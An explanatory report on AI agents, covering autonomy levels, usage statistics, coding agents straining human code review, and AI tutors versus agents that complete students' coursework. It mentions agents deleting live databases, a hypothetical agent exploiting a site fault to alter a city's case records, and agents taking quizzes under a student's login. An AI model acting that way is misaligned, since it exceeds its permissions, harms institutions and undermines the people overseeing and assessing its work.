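# AI agents that act on their own, and what they do to online institutions

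## From answering questions to taking actions

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and on its own it produces only text. The tools are other software, such as a web browser, an email account, a database, or a program that runs code. Two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, date from 2025, and their first users were programmers. By June 2026, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

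The line between agents and chatbots is blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, counted how often the company's agent, Codex, and its chatbot, ChatGPT, called on outside tools. In one week of June 2026, Codex did so in 60.3% of exchanges and ChatGPT in 21.9%. Some chatbot sessions therefore involve a little action, and some agent sessions are only conversation.

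### The agent loop

Suppose a driver gets a parking fine on a street where the sign had fallen down, and has a photograph to prove it. A chatbot can draft a good letter of appeal, but the driver still has to find out where to send it, attach the photograph, meet the deadline and remember to follow up if no one replies.

An agent can take on those chores as well. The driver states the goal of having the fine cancelled. The model writes a plan to find the city's appeals portal, check the deadline, prepare the evidence, submit the appeal and watch for the reply. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what the tool should do, such as opening the city's parking page in the browser. A program that surrounds the model carries out the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input. The observation might show that the page sets a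 limit of 14 days and rejects large image files. The model then uses everything gathered so far to write the next step, in this case a call to shrink the photograph. The cycle continues until the model writes a closing message, needs something that only the driver can supply, or reaches a limit that the developer has set. A week later, the same loop can start again to check the driver's inbox and send the parking office a reminder.

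The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (quoted in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). An agent can run on the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it differs in its tools and its permission to use them. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorts these tools by their direct effect. Perception tools fetch and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

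Tools for taking actions let an AI agent directly affect people other than its user. A poor draft harms nobody until somebody sends it, but once an agent submits an appeal, a clerk who never chose to use AI must open, read and answer it.

Mistakes also last longer. The driver can catch a wrong date in the chatbot's letter before posting it, but if the agent types the wrong date into the form, it becomes part of the case file, and the driver may not find out until the city turns the appeal down. Stein cites cases where the same kind of error did far more damage, in which agents in real use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

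Agents also make it easier to repeat a task. An agent can file a second appeal with a few more passes through the loop, where a person would spend another evening. The same instructions work for one fine, for ten, or for the ten thousand that a company might handle on behalf of its customers. The parking office's work in reading each appeal does not shrink by a similar amount.

### Levels of autonomy

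Autonomy is how much an agent does between one human decision and the next. Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and notes the later levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role left to the user. The table below illustrates these levels with the parking appeal instead of the original example, a research report on the economics of generative AI.

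| Level | The user's role | How the parking appeal would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The driver runs the appeal and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as a summary of the rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | Driver and agent share out the work; the driver can edit the agent's text or take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for facts and preferences; the driver steers by message |
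| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for a password, a blocker or a sign-off on a consequential step, such as the final submission |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the driver can read a log and press an emergency stop |

The level names are easy to confuse with those of an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside this one. The older scale names its levels after the AI's role, so its "consultant" is a machine that waits for a person to call on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the person and the machine leads.

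Feng and colleagues kept the model, the tools and the request the same at all five levels to support their argument that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so a very capable agent that must ask before every step has little autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Both matter to a parking office, because an agent with only a calculator can't affect the office however long it runs.

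Anthropic describes autonomy as something that the model, the user and the product produce together, which casts some doubt on the idea that it is a design choice. Its data on Claude Code support that view. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, so autonomy varied among users of the same product. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. An institution could learn that maximum from the certificate, but not how closely anyone was supervising the agent when it submitted a particular form.

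### How much autonomy people grant

The most direct measurements come from the same study, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The company measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the fall: the number of users doubled within weeks, and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

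Turn duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in less time, and new users with small requests lower the figures even while experienced users delegate more. Durations also grew smoothly across the release of new models, whereas improved capability alone would probably have caused jumps. Anthropic concludes that users' trust and ambition played a part, as did product improvements.

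People may still be watching during longer turns. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Both figures rely on classifications by Claude, which tended to see human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so submitting the parking appeal would presumably count as irreversible too. The irreversible share is low partly because agents spend so much of their activity reading and editing the user's own files.

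Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. One instruction set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study excludes sessions that run with no person at the keyboard, where autonomy is likely to be highest. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity.

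From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans no longer ask for approval of each action by default. An automated check lets most actions through and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as the reason that users had approved 97% of the requests, many of them probably by reflex. Feng and colleagues had warned that approval at their fourth level can become a rubber stamp. The 97% is Anthropic's own figure, given in support of its product decision, and most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "a human approved it" when an agent submits a form to a public office.

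### How far use has spread beyond software

Most of this evidence concerns programmers. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that 67% were for software and IT work, and that these tools accounted for 90% of downloads. The 90% figure is probably inflated because the downloads come from two registries that programmers use, and a download does not prove that anybody used the tool. The shift toward action tools is more relevant to institutions. These tools rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use between November 2024 and February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent with such a tool can fill in any web form that a person can, whether or not the form's owner has prepared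 for it.

By the summer of 2026, people still used agents mainly for programming in the coding products, but not in the newer office products. Software tasks were the most common use of Codex in every group that Johnston and colleagues examined, although OpenAI reported that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users and were growing in number more than three times as fast as developers. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 for people who do not program. Its report *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from May and found that business operations, such as compiling reports and reconciling spreadsheets, accounted for 33.4%, and software development for 8.7%.

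Fewer than 1% of active users on personal OpenAI accounts had used Codex in the preceding four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts. But individual Codex users are requesting larger tasks. The share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person at least eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those hours from a sample of 0.1% of accounts, and the figures count requests, whether or not Codex completed them.

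### What agents can do, and why the hours do not match

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was nearly five hours when Anthropic published its autonomy study. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at that point, but this is the time Claude spent working, not the time a human would need for the same work, so the two figures don't show that people used only about a seventh of what the model could do.

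The division makes no sense because the two quantities measure different things. METR's hours describe how difficult a task is, and an agent may finish a five-hour task in a fraction of that time, while Anthropic's minutes measure elapsed time. METR's tests also run without anyone to interrupt or answer questions, and mistakes have no consequences. In Claude Code, a turn ends whenever the agent stops to ask a question, and a long turn may even be a failed one. Anthropic acknowledges most of this but still believes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. Its better evidence comes from inside the company, where the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

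The time horizon has since lengthened, doubling about every four months in METR's original series. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but progress on other tasks was patchier. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult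 for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues, from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff, that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests.

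Much of this dispute matters less to a parking office than to a research laboratory, because an appeal takes a person perhaps an hour to write and the office has to answer even a poor one.

### Three ways of reaching an institution

An online institution is an organisation or shared resource that takes requests, submissions or visits over the internet under its own rules. Examples include the city's parking portal, a court's filing system, a library catalogue, a scientific journal and a repository where volunteers maintain software.

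Agents affect such an institution in three ways. First, they read its pages. The driver's agent opens the appeals page, the fee table and the street plan, and each page uses a little of the server's capacity, which matters once agent traffic grows. Second, they submit requests. The agent files the appeal, and a member of staff has to decide it. Agentic flooding occurs when agents make these requests so numerous, or so long and complex, that the service struggles to handle them. Third, they act on its systems without permission. For example, if the upload fails, the agent might get into the case system through a fault in the site and change the record.

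Stein's categories do not quite line up with these. Perception tools correspond to reading, but an agent can use the same action tool for both submission and unauthorised action. The difference is whether the institution permits the action. The driver may have told the agent to do whatever it takes, but that does not give it the right to alter the city's records. Even permitted submissions can be a problem, since ten thousand appeals may each follow the rules and still be more than the office can answer. Readers alone can overload a library catalogue that accepts no submissions, while a small court may handle its web traffic easily and still fall months behind on its filings.

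## Coworker agents: more output, and more to check

The parking office can use agents too. Suppose drivers keep complaining that the city's appeals portal rejects large photographs. One of the programmers who maintain the portal could fix the upload page or hand the job to a coworker agent, which is an agent that an organisation assigns work to much as it does to staff. The best evidence on coworker agents comes from software companies, because programmers' tools record who wrote each change, who checked it and when it went into use.

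### How a company sets up a coworker agent

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. Each usually edits a branch, which is a separate copy of the main version, and saves the edits in small batches called commits. They then open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the edits to the main version. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections and, if they are satisfied, merge it. From time to time the team packages the main version as a release for users.

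A coworker agent fits into the same routine. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the agent that GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, introduced in May 2025. A programmer assigns it a written task, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a temporary cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The programmer then gets a notification and can merge the draft or ask for revisions.

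GitHub's agent works from its own account, and its pull requests usually name the person who assigned the task as a co-author or reviewer. With other agents, programmers often commit the work under their own names, so a colleague who reviews the change may not know that an agent wrote it. Permissions also vary. The agents that Demirer and colleagues studied could open a pull request but not publish a release, and OpenAI's Codex had no internet access until June 2025. Teams can give Claude Code standing instructions in a file that it reads at the start of each session.

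Each task has its own branch and machine, so one programmer can run several agents at once. Approval happens mainly at the merge, when somebody has to decide whether each agent's change is ready.

### From writing to specifying and reviewing

A programmer who has an agent fix the upload page must decide in advance more of the details they would otherwise settle while writing the code. Here, the portal must accept photographs of up to 20 megabytes and still refuse files that are not images, and the agent must leave the deadline check alone. After the agent writes and tests the code, the programmer has to read a change they did not write and work out whether it meets those conditions and whether the agent altered anything it shouldn't have.

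Anthropic's data on Claude Code, in which people made most of the planning decisions, suggest that a good specification helps. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% when the user appeared to have intermediate knowledge or better. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

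Reviewing can easily become the slowest part of the work. Suppose a team has five people who write changes and one who checks them. A change takes 50 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check, so in an eight-hour day the writers finish 48 changes and the reviewer checks them all. If agents cut the writing time to a tenth, the writers produce 480 changes a day, but the reviewer still checks only 48. The team completes no more than before, and the queue grows by 432 unread changes a day.

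The team can complete more changes by moving people from writing to checking. With two people writing and four checking, it completes 192 changes a day, four times the original number. Even if writing took no time, six people checking all day would complete only 288.

A company can make this adjustment because it employs both the writers and the reviewers. Volunteers who receive pull requests from strangers cannot, and neither can the parking office that receives appeals from drivers, because the people who save time on writing do not work for them.

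### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline.

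Some of that increase may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and compared that change with their colleagues' in the same month. Of the 564 developers with enough data, 451 adopted an AI tool and 113 never did. The researchers' preferred model controls for lasting differences between developers and for anything that affected everyone in a given month. By this estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came at adoption and the rest built up with use.

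The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers treated adoption as a single step, their estimates ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and the results from the two most cautious methods were not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think those two methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance, so developers probably weren't meeting the target just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most about a fifth of the gain. As He and colleagues acknowledge, these findings don't establish what the additional code was worth, and they had no release records to show how much of it reached customers.

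They call their results an "upper envelope" because conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, had many new repositories and did not cap spending on AI tools. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A city with an old portal and a fixed budget would probably gain less.

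### How the company kept up with review

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

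Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Changes that got a full human review were merged no faster. In 2026, one in ten of them took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

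The effect on quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. AI-written changes were merged as often as comparable changes by the same people, so it is not clear that the agents caused the decline. But merging is a weak sign of quality once review has become more lenient. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative, and their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes, after accounting for their higher overall activity. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss faults that no one has found yet or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

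Other companies have had more trouble getting agents' work merged. LinearB, which sells software for measuring programmers' productivity, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish report on the analysis, agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests and 92% of people's within 30 days, while weaker organisations merged only 37% of agents'. One likely reason is that nobody feels responsible for getting an agent's change merged.

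The amount of human review depends partly on who is using the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

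Agents that check their own work are already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if people think review is a problem. Still, an agent that misunderstood a request when writing code may well repeat the misunderstanding when reviewing that code.

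### From pull requests to software that people use

Demirer and colleagues studied later stages of the process, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when agents were less widespread, and compared the changes in their output. The table below shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, supervised agents work alongside the programmer, and independent agents complete a task alone.

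| Output | Added by autocomplete | Added by supervised agents | Added by independent agents | Combined, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

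Commits rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable because the release figure leaves out independent agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

Developers released more software, but people did not use more of it. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps did not rise on Google's Android store or its browser extension store either. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them, but the data do not show which.

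To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the previous stage and the human work needed to use it. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily more input can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Even an unlimited supply of input would then raise the next stage's output by only 59%. In the model, a 2.5-fold rise in pull requests leads to a 1.5-fold rise in repositories and a 1.28-fold rise in releases, close to the measured results. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that people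 do not shift their effort to the later stages. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Demirer recommends that companies make this shift.

Despite their different headline figures, the two studies found similar increases in pull requests, which rose 2.09-fold at the company that He and colleagues studied and 2.5-fold on GitHub. The gains on GitHub shrank substantially after that stage, for which the company study has no data. Applying the GitHub formula to the company's increase gives a rise in releases of about 26%, but a business with paying customers may turn more of its code into releases than the average GitHub user does. The company's release records would help show whether it does.

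The developers also differ in how active they are. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage gain, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62% among the most active. Full-time engineers at a company are probably more like the most active group.

A study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton supports the idea that review absorbs much of the gain from AI. Its latest version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (Woodruff 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code* reports that AI increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the economists found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

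### Use beyond software

Large companies are nevertheless expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a survey of managers and staff that the consultancy McKinsey ran between May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Tinkoff and colleagues add that organisations are still learning to manage the costs of AI and trying to capture more of the benefits that workers get from using it individually.

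Agents have spread furthest in office functions. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all 1,719 respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, against 3% in manufacturing. Respondents were reporting on their own organisations, and McKinsey is a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI.

Office work may be harder to check than code. Anthropic reports that writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. About 26% of sessions by people outside software occupations showed firm evidence of success, close to the 30% for software workers. But these success rates come from ordinary use, where people choose their own tasks, and much of the firm evidence is passing tests and saved code. A programmer can test whether the upload page accepts a large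 photograph, but a manager who receives an agent's summary of 200 parking appeals has to read at least some of the appeals to know whether the summary is right.

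## Tutor agents, and agents that take the course for the student

Schools and colleges are giving students tutor agents to help them learn, while some students are using their own agents to do the coursework. A course is meant to change what a student knows, and an essay or a quiz score is only indirect evidence of that. A teacher therefore cannot check learning as directly as a manager can check an agent's summary against the original appeals.

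### What a tutor agent does

Suppose a pupil solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 25/3 because they added 5 to the right side instead of subtracting it. If the pupil asks a chatbot for help, it will usually explain why x = 5. A tutor agent withholds the answer and asks the pupil what they did with the 5. It records the mistake, sets 2x + 7 = 15 to see whether the pupil repeats it, and tells the teacher if half the class makes the same mistake.

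To choose the next exercise, the tutor has to estimate what the student knows. One standard method tracks the probability that the student has each skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose the tutor starts at 50% and assumes that students who have the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, while those who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 11%. A simpler rule is to move on after three correct answers in a row. According to Brookings, a US research institute, older tutoring software already modelled students this way, and language models are now replacing its scripted dialogue and feedback.

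Few tools do all of this. The Hechinger Report describes one that comes close, a tutor for the programming language Python. It continuously adjusted the difficulty of problems to the student's performance and use of the chatbot. Students with this personalised sequence did better on the final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

Eedi, a maths platform in British schools, sets the order of topics and opens a tutoring session when a pupil answers a question wrongly. In a 2025 trial, LearnLM, a language model that Google adapted for teaching, conducted some of the conversations. It received the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception, but no information about earlier sessions.

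The University of Maryland's study assistant is closer to a chatbot than an agent, because it depends on students coming to it with questions. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to search materials the instructor has selected and answer questions about them. Instructors can choose a tutoring mode and adjust their teaching based on what students ask.

### The Maryland trial

The university tested this assistant before offering it to everyone. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would have the assistant on their course sites.

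Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian article on the trial, gives the difference as 4.12 points out of 100, among 1,353 students. When the researchers also included similar courses, the estimate shrank to 0.29 standard deviations, or 2.88 points, and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

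Recorded participation on the course platform, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course sections. Students were also active on fewer days and viewed fewer pages. But Playtech reports no significant difference in the share of assignments students handed in, so much of the decline probably came from other activities, such as discussions.

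Liu and colleagues suspect that the assistant replaced some of the work that students learn from. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

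But only 14.63% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those who did had only one session. If usage was similar in the same-course sections and users accounted for the whole loss, they would have lost an average of about 28 points out of 100. That is hard to believe, since most of them asked only a few questions. Either the assistant's presence also affected students who never opened it, or part of the difference has another cause.

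Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and the study's senior author, favours the first possibility. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), she suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled approval of AI in general and prompted students to use other tools. This would fit the low usage, but it is conjecture. Chance may also have contributed, because randomly dividing only 30 instructors can put more of the strict graders in one group.

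The assistant is in 40 courses, but the university is still holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

### Why other trials found gains

Several trials of AI tutors have had better results. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested a tutor at Harvard using instructions their team had written for each lesson (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Each of 194 physics students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi compared LearnLM with human tutors and written hints for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). The largest trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, whose instructors designed their own AI tools (Li, Bray and colleagues, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

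Two school trials were less encouraging. KVIA's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Some practised maths with ordinary ChatGPT and some with a version that gave only hints. *One Click Away* is a two-year study of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on Khan Academy's practice site.

| Trial | How students came to use the AI | What the researchers measured | Result |
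|---|---|---|---|
| 19 universities | Instructors built it into their own courses | Supervised exams | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| Harvard | In a scheduled lesson | Test after the lesson | Median of 4.5 points, against 3.5 after a class |
| Eedi | The platform opened a chat after a wrong answer | First question on the next topic | 66.2% correct, against 60.7% with human tutors and 56.2% with written hints |
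| Turkey, ordinary ChatGPT | During practice sessions at school | Test without AI | 17% lower |
| Turkey, hints only | During practice sessions at school | Test without AI | No difference |
| Khanmigo | Pupils could message it during practice | Maths achievement | 0.06–0.08 standard deviations higher over a school year, similar to practice without AI |

One likely reason for the gap is that students in the Harvard and Eedi trials could hardly avoid the tutor. The Harvard sessions took place at home, but KQED reports that the researchers scheduled them and supervised them over Zoom. No one scheduled or supervised pupils' use of Khanmigo in this way. Nearly all pupils tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

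The short trials also gave students little chance to cut back on other work. Someone with an hour-long lesson and a test straight afterwards cannot skip office hours or stop posting in discussions, as a Maryland student could over a semester. The Harvard result therefore shows that a well-prepared AI lesson can beat a good class, but it doesn't show how having the tutor available all term would affect grades.

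Whether a tutor gives away answers also matters. The Turkish students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems but then did worse on the test, and many had asked it for the answer. The version that gave hints avoided this harm but didn't improve test scores. However, the researchers had also supplied that version with correct solutions, while ordinary ChatGPT got only about half of the problems right.

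Students can do better when their access to a tutor is unrestricted. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students a tutor straight away and made others read on their own first. Those with unrestricted access did better on the exam. Timing may matter more than the amount of help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that an AI tutor in a maths practice program was most useful just after a mistake, when it helped students get the next attempt right.

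In the Eedi trial, human tutors checked every message before the pupil saw it, so the trial compared a human working with AI to a human working alone. The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most a trivial edit, and a review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Tutors made many of the larger edits to keep the model from asking pupils too many questions. The 5.5-point advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Google and Eedi ran the trial on their own products.

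The study by Li and colleagues is the most useful comparison with Maryland, because it also covered whole university terms. Instructors built practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that questioned students about their reasoning. Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' freedom to design these tools, since instructors know their students. But Maryland's instructors also chose their assistant's materials and mode, so the two trials differ in how much instructors designed.

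The measurements also differ. Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams, while Maryland used final grades, which can include homework done with any tool. Li and colleagues also compared each class with its own earlier terms, which removes lasting differences in how strictly instructors grade. Their main analysis left out two classes whose instructors had not properly carried out their plans, but the results were similar with those classes included. Their estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.06 to 0.59, and they cannot tell which designs worked.

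Researchers at Stanford University reviewed 52 trials and similar studies of AI in education. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently. Read cautiously, the Maryland result suggests that putting a chatbot on a course site and leaving students to find a use for it is a poor way to introduce a tutor.

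### An agent that takes the course

A student can also use an agent to avoid learning altogether. In an August 2026 New York Times article, which The Indian Express reprinted, Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder described how a student can tell an agent to "log in and complete my quiz", and it will do so inside the college's course platform.

Asynchronous courses are the most exposed to agents that do the student's work. Their students watch recorded lectures and submit work in their own time, often without meeting the instructor, even on video. An agent with a browser and the student's password can open the week's page, play the lecture and take the quiz. It can also write the paper and reply to classmates in the discussion forum, and repeat all this every week until the end of term. More than half of American college students took at least one online class last year, compared with about a third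 in 2019.

Agents can usually do the coursework itself. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can already produce credible solutions or reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment" in its undergraduate curriculum, including proofs and coding problems. This is the committee's judgement rather than a test result, and it does not cover laboratory work or oral presentations. But if it holds for MIT's assignments, it probably holds for those of most introductory online courses.

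Instructors' accounts suggest that agents and chatbots already do much of this work, but the accounts do not show how much. Kathryn Kysar, a community college instructor, has had students fail a basic punctuation test and soon afterwards submit excellent work full of semicolons. Another instructor, Karen Costa, began to wonder whether she was talking only to bots. Neither could easily tell an agent that had logged in by itself from a student who had pasted in a chatbot's text.

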